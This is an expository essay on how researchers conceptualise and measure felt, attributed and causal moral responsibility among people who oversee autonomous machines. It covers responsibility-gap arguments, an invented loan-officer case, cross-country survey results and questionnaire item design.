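# Measuring felt moral responsibility for oneself and for autonomous machines

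## What felt responsibility is and what it can be compared with

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person says or shows they feel for an outcome or a task. Organizational psychologists have asked employees about it since the 1970s. Researchers now ask similar questions of people who work with or oversee autonomous machines, and some also ask how responsible the machine is. These questions concern a common arrangement in which a machine does most of the work and a person watches, signs off or steps in. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether that person feels responsible, but they have to decide which of several meanings of "responsible" they intend.

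In an invented case, a loan officer at a bank receives refusals drafted by an AI system. She approves the refusal of a baker who wants to buy a second oven. The system has matched him to the unpaid debt of another man with the same name. The credit file, one click away, shows a different date of birth, but she does not open it. The baker could have repaid the loan comfortably. Without the oven, he loses a supply contract. The bank finds the mistake when he complains some weeks later.

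### Kinds of responsibility

In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the story of a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsibility", which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. His contemporary Joel Feinberg counted ten or eleven. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits both with showing that earlier writers switched between senses without noticing, and complains that many philosophers still do. Capacity responsibility, in Hart's list, means having the mental abilities that a responsible agent needs. The loan officer is a competent adult, so her capacity is not in doubt.

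Her role responsibility is the duty that comes with her job, which is to make sure the refusals she signs are correct and fair. She had this duty before the baker applied, and she has it whether or not she thinks about it.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The officer's approval, the system's false match and the developer's decision to let the system match people by name all contributed to the refusal. Contributing to an outcome does not automatically make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If the person had no reason to expect an explosion, it is doubtful that they are blameworthy, even though they clearly contributed to it.

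Legal responsibility depends on local law and often overlaps with moral responsibility. Under strict liability, however, a person is legally responsible for certain harms even if she could not have prevented them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* explains. Such a rule could oblige the bank to compensate the baker even if everyone who worked there had behaved well. Outside the courts, too, a person can owe compensation without deserving blame. A customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the owner something for it, though nobody need think badly of her.

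A person is morally responsible for an outcome when blame or praise for it would be fitting. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually thought that this requires the person to control what they do and know what they are doing. The officer had the authority to overturn the draft and could have opened the file with one click, and both facts count against her. The case against her would be weaker if the bank had allowed her only twenty seconds per application or had hidden the date of birth from her screen. Some philosophers hold that with certain machines nobody has enough control or knowledge to be justly blamed for the harm the machine causes, and they call this a responsibility gap.

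Most of this concerns a refusal already sent. People also speak of responsibility for things still to be done, such as a parent's responsibility for looking after a child. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the backward-looking kind retrospective and the forward-looking kind prospective, and notes that the two are usually linked, so that because a captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, others will hold him responsible for a shipwreck. But the link is loose. The officer is responsible for forty applications on Monday morning, and by evening perhaps one of them has led to an outcome that anybody would blame her for.

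Ordinary people seem to make a similar division when they judge others. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two online surveys of about 200 people each on bail decisions that a human or an AI program either advised on or made. The surveys covered eight notions of responsibility. Ratings of task, authority, skill and obligation tended to go together, and ratings of cause, blame or praise, and liability formed another group. The duty to justify one's decision belonged to neither. Respondents were reading about somebody else's decisions, so the result does not show that feelings about one's own work divide the same way. But a questionnaire writer has good reason not to assume that a person who agrees "this is my task" would also agree "I am to blame".

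### Three quantities that can come apart

A researcher studying the officer's case could measure three quantities. The first is her felt responsibility, which only she can report or show. The second is attributed responsibility, which is how responsible a person judges another party to be. The baker may judge the officer, the officer may judge the machine, and a newspaper reader may judge both of them and the developer. The third is what the officer contributed or did, which the researcher can often get from records without asking anyone's opinion.

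Suppose the officer, after hearing about the lost contract, rates her own responsibility at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Her colleagues give her a 2 and the machine a 6, because everyone in the office signs what the system drafts. According to the bank's log, she spent twenty seconds on the application, and clicking "reject" would have stopped the refusal. So she feels very responsible, her colleagues hold her only slightly responsible, and the outcome depended heavily on what she did.

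If the bank had set the software to send the letter at noon whatever she clicked, her contribution would be zero. Her 6 and her colleagues' 2 would stay the same if none of them knew about the setting. The baker, who has only seen her signature, might give her a 7. This case also shows why contribution should be kept separate from conduct. An officer who spent ten minutes on the file and found the wrong date of birth would have done her work well, but under this setting the baker would have received the same letter.

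These numbers alone don't establish whether she is morally responsible. A conscientious person can feel guilty about something she could not have prevented, onlookers can blame the wrong employee, and the person at the switch contributed to an explosion without obviously deserving blame for it. Concluding that someone is morally responsible requires an argument from facts about control, knowledge and other things, and measurement can supply some of those facts.

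Published measures do not always separate the kinds of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) uses a scenario similar to the invented baker's case, in which an employee assesses loan applications with either an AI system or a second employee. Participants moved a slider between the two team members to show on whom the outcome mainly depended, who was most responsible for it, and who should take most of the punishment. The paper groups all three questions under responsibility attribution, but a sensible reader could answer them differently in the baker's case. The outcome depended largely on the system, which produced the false match. The officer was perhaps more responsible, since checking was her job. Only she could be punished, since there is little point in disciplining software. An average of the three answers would be hard to interpret, because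 the same middling figure could come from a reader who thinks causation was evenly split and from one who thinks the machine caused the harm and the human should be punished for it.

### Feeling obliged and feeling to blame

Jønsson and Fasano (2025), in *Theorizing subjective responsibility at work*, looked for a psychological theory of felt responsibility and found very little. None of the 25 relevant articles that remained from their main database search was a theoretical work on the subject, so they assembled a definition from scattered earlier uses. They define subjective responsibility as feeling obliged to take initiative or precautions so that something of value goes well and errors do not happen. They contrast it with "objective" responsibility, which consists of job descriptions, formal goals and social expectations that exist outside the person's head. The officer's contract gives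 her objective responsibility whether or not she feels responsible.

This definition of responsibility is forward-looking. An officer who feels responsible in this sense opens the credit file because something in the draft bothers her, or asks for a second field in the matching rule before anyone has complained. Feeling blameworthy comes later, in response to a failure. Jønsson and Fasano treat guilt, like pride after a success, as a result of having taken responsibility, although they report that other psychologists put blame at the center of the concept.

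People can feel obliged to be careful when making a decision without feeling guilty afterwards, and the reverse is also possible. A loan officer may check every document, be deceived by a forged bank statement, and feel no guilt when the loan goes wrong. Another may sign forty drafts without thinking about them, then feel guilty about the baker a month later. If a researcher asks the second officer "How responsible do you feel for this decision?" after the bad news has arrived, she will give a high rating, but that would be poor evidence that she felt obliged to be careful when she signed.

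Jønsson and Fasano do not require the feeling to be moral. They think its moral character depends on what a person feels responsible for, and that responsibility for efficient production involves a different sort of ethics from responsibility for the climate. An officer at the bank can feel a strong obligation to clear the morning's queue. That obligation fits the definition as well as an obligation to treat applicants fairly does, but it would push her to sign faster. A question about responsibility "for your work" would not distinguish the two obligations.

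Jønsson and Fasano propose that people feel more responsible when they believe they have the power and competence to act on that responsibility. The evidence is mostly correlational and comes from ordinary jobs. One meta-analysis they cite, covering 23 studies, found that employees with more autonomy reported more responsibility for the outcomes of their work. If this also holds for work with machines, an officer who believes she cannot really change what the system decides will feel less responsible, whatever her contract requires. Jønsson and Fasano offer no questionnaire, and their model as a whole has not yet been tested.

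### Accountability

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's decision to someone else. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls this other party a forum. An agent is accountable to a forum that can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent and impose sanctions. The bank's audit committee is such a forum for the loan officer. The baker can ask her for reasons, but if he cannot reach a regulator or a court, he cannot impose sanctions, so she is not accountable to him under Kun's definition.

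Felt accountability has its own research literature, which Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) review in *An accountability account*. It is a person's expectation that an audience may evaluate what she does, that she may have to explain it, and that rewards or penalties depend on the result, even if the evaluation never happens. Several researchers they cite distinguish accountability from responsibility by its external audience. An officer can feel fully responsible for files that nobody will ever reopen, while an officer who dreads the auditors may care about them and hardly at all about applicants. But Hall and colleagues note that some authors use the two words interchangeably and that many count responsibility as a component of accountability, so a scale's name is weak evidence of what its questions cover.

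A person can also contribute to an event that nobody will ever demand an explanation for. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which somebody leaves an empty seat between two strangers on a bus, and the two meet and later marry.

A person may also have to give an account without having done wrong. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who sets the rules for an AI agent in advance and then lets it act owes an answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the bank manager who approved the name-matching rule would owe the baker an explanation even if the rule had looked reasonable to everyone at the time. This is a position in moral philosophy, and people who reject it may still feel drawn to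 it when they fill in a questionnaire.

### Human oversight

The officer's approval is supposed to be a form of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The overseer monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. For the officer, monitoring would include verification, which means checking the draft against other information, such as the credit file, before accepting it. Intervening would mean correcting the draft, stopping it or passing the application to someone senior. The officer does neither when she spends twenty seconds on the draft and clicks to approve it.

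Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, not by what the overseer feels. An officer may catch the wrong date of birth out of habit while feeling little responsibility, or miss it despite feeling a great deal. To intervene, an overseer also needs enough understanding to recognize that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organization that supplies neither gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so, and creates an illusion of human control. High felt responsibility among such overseers would show only that they had accepted a duty they could not carry out.

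### The vocabulary of questionnaires

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire, and its target is the party it asks about, such as oneself, the machine, the developer or another person. A rating scale is the ordered set of answers a respondent chooses from. Lima and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One of their items was the statement that it was the agent's task to protect the defendant's rights, and another was that the agent should compensate those harmed by a new offense. Both items have the same target, the agent, but they are about different kinds of responsibility.

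Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, apart from random error. Validity is whether the measure captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid. The loan officer might answer "I am responsible for the decisions I sign" with a 7 every month for a year, and mean only that signing them is in her job description. Lima and colleagues checked for misreadings of this kind before their surveys began. They sat with six people working through the draft questionnaire, asked them to restate the statements in their own words, and reworded some statements as a result.

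## The responsibility gap argument and the questions it leaves to measurement

Some of the research on how people judge autonomous machines began as a response to the philosophical argument for a responsibility gap. The argument is about who deserves blame, so a questionnaire cannot test it directly. But philosophers on both sides have also made claims about how ordinary people react when machines cause harm, and researchers can test those claims.

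### Machines that keep learning

The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for the actions of machines that go on learning while in use. With simpler devices, the manufacturer tells the operator what the device will do, in a manual or through common knowledge, and the operator then takes responsibility for using it. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias thinks society would treat this as an accident and share the cost.

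Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard the ground was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole anyway. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars. Put as numbered steps, Matthias's argument is roughly this:

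1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own behavior as they learn in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or prevent everything they do.
3. Some harmful actions of these machines are therefore outside the control of every maker and operator, and it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible.
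4. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. Society therefore faces a growing class of harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Most of the paper defends the claim about prediction. The author of a conventional program writes every instruction and can find a mistake by reading the code. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can check for mistakes by reading, so its makers have to run test cases and check the output. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, and they cannot improve without making mistakes. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best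 possible average, but that proof would not have helped it foresee or prevent this wait.

Matthias considers human oversight but dismisses it quickly. His example is a system that detects lung cancer in tissue samples, which its designers have set to raise false alarms rather than miss a tumor. A pathologist could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias says the system exists for places that have no pathologist. This reasoning does not apply to all machines, because organizations also buy them to save time or money and keep a qualified person to check the output, as the bank does in the invented loan case. His better point is that supervision fails if the machine has information its operator lacks or acts too fast for a person to follow. In such cases an overseer is present but may lack the control that the argument requires.

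*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) divides this loss of control into two parts. Engineers lose causal control when learning changes what a system can do, and they lose epistemic control when they can no longer understand how it gets from input to output. Testing one copy of a product also becomes less informative, since copies that leave the factory identical may learn different things. But Porter and colleagues add that ignorance does not always excuse people, because someone can be blameworthy for taking too little care to find out whether her actions will cause harm.

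The baker's case from the previous section therefore doesn't fit the argument well, because any developer could have foreseen that two customers might share a name, and the loan officer could have opened the file. The case would fit better if the system had learned from a year of the bank's records to refuse a group of creditworthy applicants, for reasons nobody had chosen, and if nothing in the file had looked wrong.

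Matthias ended by calling for changes in moral practice and law. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### A weapon that commits a war crime

Matthias says his gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines, and he says little about whether a machine could be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes up that question too. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument can also be set out in steps:

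1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers who were not negligent are not responsible for the choices of a system they built to make its own choices.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible for those choices either, once the weapon really selects its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
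5. So nobody is responsible, and it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares holding programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon does to holding parents responsible for children who have grown up and left home. The officer's responsibility is harder to rule out, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and armies want to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow thinks this comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable but fails for one that chooses its targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

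His argument about the machine depends on punishment. He says that being morally responsible means being a fitting target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot capable of that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

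In this argument, the humans are not responsible because they lack control, and the machine is not responsible because it cannot be punished. The argument depends on both claims. A critic who rejects the claim about punishment still has other reasons not to blame the machine. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, points out that present systems have no intentions and do not respond to moral reasons, and he likens blaming them to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. There is no such substitute for the claim about control. If people can be responsible for things they do not control, the officer may be responsible after all. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether people can be responsible in this way.

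Sparrow grants that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to drop the requirement, because combat is becoming faster than human reactions and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its overseer. He also doubts that approval is enough when the person relies on a machine for the facts. For example, a fighter pilot may fire at an icon that an AI system has labeled hostile, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is really responsible if the label is wrong. Many people who oversee machines in civilian jobs also rely on a machine for the facts.

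### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher moves from weapons to everyday robots and from ethics toward psychology. He separates compensation from retribution. Insurance funds or strict liability rules can provide compensation when there is no culprit. Retribution means punishing people because they deserve it and in proportion to their wrongdoing. Danaher thinks people can deserve such punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it.

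Danaher argues that people who see a harm look for a culprit to punish, and that robots will cause more and more harm for which neither the robots nor their makers will be culpable. People will then want to punish someone when there is no fitting target, and this mismatch is the retribution gap. The claim that no maker is culpable comes from the earlier argument, and anyone who rejects it will think people can find a fitting target. Danaher adds the claim that people will want to punish someone. He cites evidence that people readily see events as the work of an agent, punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and choose punishments based more on blameworthiness than on deterrence.

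Danaher sees a danger of scapegoating, in which people punish someone who does not deserve it and companies steer blame toward their robots. If courts keep refusing to punish anyone, people may also lose trust in the law. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, mentions a possible early example. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tires, apparently in retaliation.

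### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a person can be responsible for harm she could not control at the time. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk and chose to take it. They think the same holds for a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. He cannot predict when or where it will kill civilians, but he knows, or should have found out, that it might.

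Sparrow and his critics draw opposite conclusions from the same example. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to be responsible for their actions but too independent for their commanders to control. He concludes that nobody is responsible for the civilians they kill. Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to say that the officer who armed the child is responsible, and they seem right about this example. But arming a child is wrong whatever happens next. A commander who deploys a carefully tested weapon for good reasons has a better excuse, and if he deserves blame for taking a risk, it is presumably less than a pilot deserves for deliberately bombing prisoners. Lauwaert and Oimann's reply makes the gap much smaller but does not close it, and they also accept that harm of a kind nobody could foresee may leave one.

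Goetze accepts that nobody may be blameworthy but argues that developers must take responsibility anyway. People sometimes have to answer for what another agent does because of a special connection to it. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement and thinks developers have it with the systems they build. He objects to solving the problem with a liability law or a professional code, because either would settle who pays or who faces discipline but not who is morally responsible. On his view, a developer can consistently believe that she must put the harm right and that she is not to blame for it. If a questionnaire only asked her how responsible she felt, her answer could reflect either belief. The retribution gap would also remain, since taking responsibility does not make her deserve punishment.

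Other philosophers object to how the argument conceives of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the disagreement to a question that Peter Strawson raised in 1962. On the older view, facts about a person's abilities, control and knowledge make her responsible, and blame is correct only if it matches those facts. Strawson proposed instead that being responsible depends on our practices of resentment, gratitude and blame. Sparrow's argument assumes the older view. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Oimann and Tollon place on Strawson's side, deny that there is a gap. Tigard stresses that these practices are flexible and include asking people to answer for what they did as well as blaming them. Coeckelbergh stresses that people are responsible to others, so the experience of those whom a technology affects matters too. Oimann and Tollon found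 no author who holds a view like Strawson's and also believes in the gap.

### What a survey cannot settle and what it can

Oimann and Tollon explain why a survey of blaming practices can't show who is responsible, even if those practices make people responsible. If most people began to blame young children as they blame adults, someone who thinks responsibility depends on abilities and control would say that most people were mistaken. A follower of Strawson could say so too, because Strawsonian theories usually require blame to be fitting, and majority agreement doesn't make it fitting. A survey is more useful to Strawson's followers, since it describes the practices from which they start. But neither side could show from a survey alone that a commander deserves blame.

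Kraaijeveld goes further, concluding that people who want to punish someone for a robot's harm, when nobody is a clear candidate for blame, should learn to restrain that wish, much as they might restrain an unwanted prejudice. He adopts an argument that anger, which produces the wish to punish, evolved because punishing had useful effects. If so, people's anger is poor evidence that punishment is right regardless of its effects. Whether or not this account is correct, a survey that found a strong wish to punish would not show whether anyone deserved punishment. The same is true of felt responsibility, as in the loan officer's case.

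Survey researchers can, however, test several claims that the philosophers have made or implied. Sparrow writes that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine, and researchers can test whether people do or whether they readily blame machines. People who blame machines may also excuse the humans involved, which would worry anyone who thinks those humans are at fault. To test whether blaming the machine reduces blame for the humans, researchers need a similar case in which a human did the machine's work.

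Researchers can also ask whether overseers themselves feel less responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) summarizes four responsibility gaps distinguished by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021). Three concern blame or the ability to get an explanation. The fourth, the active responsibility gap, is the risk that people who design or use AI systems are not aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations. A measure of felt responsibility could help determine whether they are aware and motivated, which is partly a psychological question.

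Danaher's argument also leaves open whether the wish to punish persists when there is no fitting target. It might fade as people get used to machines, or move to whoever is nearest. To find out, researchers would need to ask about punishment separately from responsibility, since people can think someone is responsible without wanting them to suffer.

### Sparrow's case in three countries

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an online experiment. They recruited 398 people through crowdworking sites in the United States, Japan and Germany. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, answered the first main question in under 15 seconds (reading time included) or was not a native speaker of the survey language. This left 307 people (103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Their average age was 38, and 42% were women.

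In the story, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system described as "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Each participant read one randomly chosen version and answered five questions in a fixed order, on scales from 1 to 7. They rated how morally wrong the bombing was, then the pilot's causal and moral responsibility for the deaths, and then the general's.

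The table shows the difference in average ratings between the two versions, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figures come from Kneer and Christen (2023), an earlier draft of the paper with the same participants.

| Rating | All | US | Japan | Germany | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 | No significant difference |
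| Pilot's moral responsibility | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | Higher for the human pilot |
| General's moral responsibility | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | Higher with the robot pilot |
| Pilot and general averaged | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | No significant difference |

People held the robot less responsible than the human pilot, but they did hold it responsible. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan. This is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's remark that people baulk at the idea of holding a machine responsible. But an average near the midpoint could also come from a group in which half the people found the question absurd and answered 1 while the rest blamed the robot heavily.

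The general was not rated lower for using a machine. In the US and Germany, his rating was clearly above the midpoint when he sent the robot and not significantly different from it when he sent Woods. In Japan, it was above the midpoint in both cases. Kneer and Christen nevertheless write that people tend to partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. The general who sends a robot is indeed rated lower than the human pilot who drops the bomb himself, which could support this claim, but the two men did different things. Comparing the same general's two ratings is fairer, and that comparison is evidence against the claim.

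Kneer and Christen take the averaged ratings as support for Danaher. They argue that if people agreed with the philosophers who believe in a gap, the combined responsibility of the general and the robot would be rated near the bottom of the scale, but it was above the midpoint in every country. The ratings do show that respondents did not see a gap in this case, but they are weaker evidence that the total stays the same whoever flies the plane. In Germany the versions differed by a third of a standard deviation, which a sample of 117 could easily miss. The study is also weak evidence about the wish to punish, because none of the five questions mentioned punishment. In a footnote to the draft, Kneer and Christen say that the evidence for innate retributivism is mixed and that ideas about retribution do not carry over neatly from punishment to blame, but they then set both points aside.

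Another doubt is that respondents may have taken "morally responsible" to mean only that the robot caused the deaths. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility first to encourage respondents to distinguish it from moral responsibility, and the average answers to the two kinds of question differed. They conclude that simple confusion can "probably be ruled out", but they call the result astonishing and recommend testing it again with other wordings and several questions instead of one. Their caution is justified. The different averages show that respondents did not treat the two questions as identical, but someone could still give the robot a 5 for moral responsibility because it did something terrible, without thinking that resentment or punishment would be fitting. The story may also have raised the ratings by describing the robot as fully capable of its own decisions. Kneer and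 Christen suggest that some people may have credited it with malice or recklessness, or treated it as if it had intentions without believing that it did.

They list other limits. They used one story, and all three countries are rich, industrialized democracies. Each person saw only one version, and people who judge both side by side may answer more consistently. Every participant was also an onlooker, so the ratings of General Smith measure attributed responsibility and don't show how responsible a real commander would feel after sending the robot.

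## Asking people how responsible they feel

To find out how responsible a commander or a loan officer feels, a researcher has to ask them, and has to choose how to word the question and when to ask it. Two researchers who make different choices can measure different things and both report them as "felt responsibility."

### A general trait or a single event

Some questionnaires treat responsibility as a lasting trait that a person brings to any situation. One is the Moral Agency Scale, which J.E. Black published in 2016. *An Introduction to the Moral Agency Scale* describes it as a measure of how much control people feel over their moral choices. EMERGE's *Moral Agency Scale (MAS)*, an entry in a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, lists its 14 statements. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up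 the ratings.

Half of the statements belong to a subscale called Responsibility, including "I feel responsible for the consequences of my actions" and "I am the one responsible for my own behavior, good and bad". Four concern outside forces, such as "Sometimes it seems like fate determines whether my actions are good or bad". Three concern pressure from other people, such as "No one can make me do something I know to be wrong". Agreeing with the statement about fate indicates less moral agency, so the researcher reverses that score before adding it.

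One of the statements about pressure is poorly suited to work with machines. Respondents get a lower score if they agree that they are less responsible when they feel pressured than when they decide on their own. But this is a reasonable opinion about excuses. Many philosophers would agree with it, and so might a loan officer whose bank allows her twenty seconds per application.

Arslan and Wong (2022), in *Measuring Personal and Social Responsibility*, developed the Responsibility Questionnaire for research on wellbeing. They tested 17 statements on 152 adults, kept eight, and used a second sample of 132 to check that the eight still formed two groups. Four are about personal responsibility, such as "I am conscientious in whatever I do, big or small", and four are about social responsibility, such as "I am responsible to do my part to make the world a better place". Scores correlated at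 .50 with conscientiousness and .58 with satisfaction with life, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who score high are therefore likely to be diligent and content, but their scores are little help in predicting how they would feel after approving a machine's mistake.

The published reliability figures for this questionnaire also need checking. Internal consistency measures how strongly people's answers to different items correlate, with a maximum of 1. Arslan and Wong report .92 and .94 for the two halves of the questionnaire, but only .86 for the whole. Their standard deviations imply about .96 for the whole, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint.

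Trait scales are much more useful for comparing people than for comparing machines. If overseers at one bank feel less responsible than overseers at another, a trait scale could help show whether the banks hired different kinds of people or gave similar people different working conditions. But an officer's belief that she is responsible for her behavior will probably not change when the bank replaces its software, even if she starts to care less about each refusal.

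To detect such a change, a researcher can ask about a particular event. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. On each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the overseer had up to seven seconds to choose an action. For some participants, an AI system had already ruled out several of the six actions on the screen. Afterwards everyone rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. The statement is about one outcome that all the participants had seen, so a difference between the groups would be hard to explain by anything except the number of actions they could choose from.

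Faas and colleagues credit the wording to Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, a study of how far people relied on a robot coworker and left responsibility to it. Participants shared a sorting and assembly task with the robot, so the drone and the crash are later additions. The question has a simple form with a long history, but any testing of the original questions may not apply to the drone version.

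Asking about a single event has drawbacks too. One crash may be unusual, and an overseer who never sees a crash has nothing to rate. A compromise is to ask about a stretch of work, such as a morning's applications, which is specific enough for the answer to reflect the machine and long enough to average out an unusual case.

### Before or after the outcome

People's answers after a harmful outcome depend partly on the harm. An overseer may feel guilty because a drone crashed rather than because she was careless, or she may play down her part to protect herself. Faas and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by making the last flight end in a crash whatever the participant chose, so a difference in outcome could not explain differences between groups.

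In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants could order mildly painful electric shocks to another person's hand and earned five euro cents per shock. After each set of 60 decisions, they rated how responsible they felt for the outcomes of their orders. Among 48 participants, those who gave higher ratings tended to have ordered fewer shocks, with a correlation of −.39. Caspar and colleagues take this as a sign that feeling responsible makes people behave better. But participants gave their ratings after the shocks, so those who had ordered many may have given lower ratings to excuse themselves.

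A rating given beforehand would help to separate these explanations, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit what she did later. It would also come closer to the forward-looking feeling of obligation that Jønsson and Fasano describe. One drawback is that the question may act as a reminder, so an officer who has just agreed that she is responsible for the next forty applications may check them more carefully. The researcher could test for this by leaving the question out for a randomly chosen group and comparing how carefully the two groups check. Another drawback is that people may find it easy to accept responsibility for harm that hasn't happened yet.

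### A duty or blame

An overseer who says "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" could mean at least three things: that she was in charge of the drone when it crashed (role responsibility), that her choice made it crash (causal responsibility), or that she deserves blame (moral responsibility). A rating of 6 out of 7 could reflect any of them.

Faas and colleagues call what this item measures "moral responsibility", but the word "morally" does not appear in it. Nor does it appear in the other statements and questions that they put to participants about the crash. These make it possible to ask about several parts of moral responsibility separately:

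| Item | Concept |
|---|---|
| "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." | Moral responsibility |
| "I caused the drone to crash." | Cause |
| "I could have prevented the drone from crashing." | Cause |
| "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone." | Knowledge |
| "I had the intention of crashing the drone." | Intention |
| "I felt like I was in control over the crash of the drone." | Control |
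| "To what extent do you think you are to blame for the drone crash?" | Blame |
| "To what extent should you be punished for the crash of the drone?" | Punishment |

The companion items can help show what people meant by "responsible". If someone strongly agrees that she was responsible and that she caused the crash, but says she is not at all to blame, she probably read "responsible" causally. The drone experiment does not settle how most people read the word. Participants who had only one action to choose from gave lower ratings for responsibility, cause and knowledge. Faas and colleagues point out that this fits the philosophical view that moral responsibility requires both causation and knowledge. But the same ratings would also result if people had taken "I was responsible" to mean "I caused it".

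Adding "morally" would make the intended meaning clearer, but people might still misunderstand it, as Kneer and Christen's doubts about their robot pilot show. The word can also sound odd when the harm is small or looks like a technical fault, so some people may reject it even though they accept that they did wrong. The Responsibility Questionnaire includes the statement "I am morally accountable for how I treat others", but this describes a general obligation and could be true of someone who has never harmed anybody.

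A researcher interested in duty needs an item about what the person had to do. The Responsibility Questionnaire has one that begins "When I am responsible for something, I always find ways to get it done". "Responsible" here means having been given a task, but the statement measures persistence more than a sense of duty. An invented item such as "It is up to me to find the errors in a draft before I approve it" would better measure the loan officer's sense of duty. An item about blame could describe a particular failure, such as "I deserve some of the blame for the refusal of the baker's loan." An officer could agree with both items, or she could accept the duty but reject the blame because the system hid the information she needed.

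### One item or several

The case for a single item is mostly practical. In one experiment described below, people rated their control after each of 72 rounds, and few would have put up with eight questions every time. A single item also prevents researchers from choosing afterwards which questions to combine.

Several items give a more reliable score than one item if they all measure the same thing, because a misreading or slip on one then affects the score less. When items measure different things, as the drone items do, their average is as hard to interpret as that of the slider questions about loan applications.

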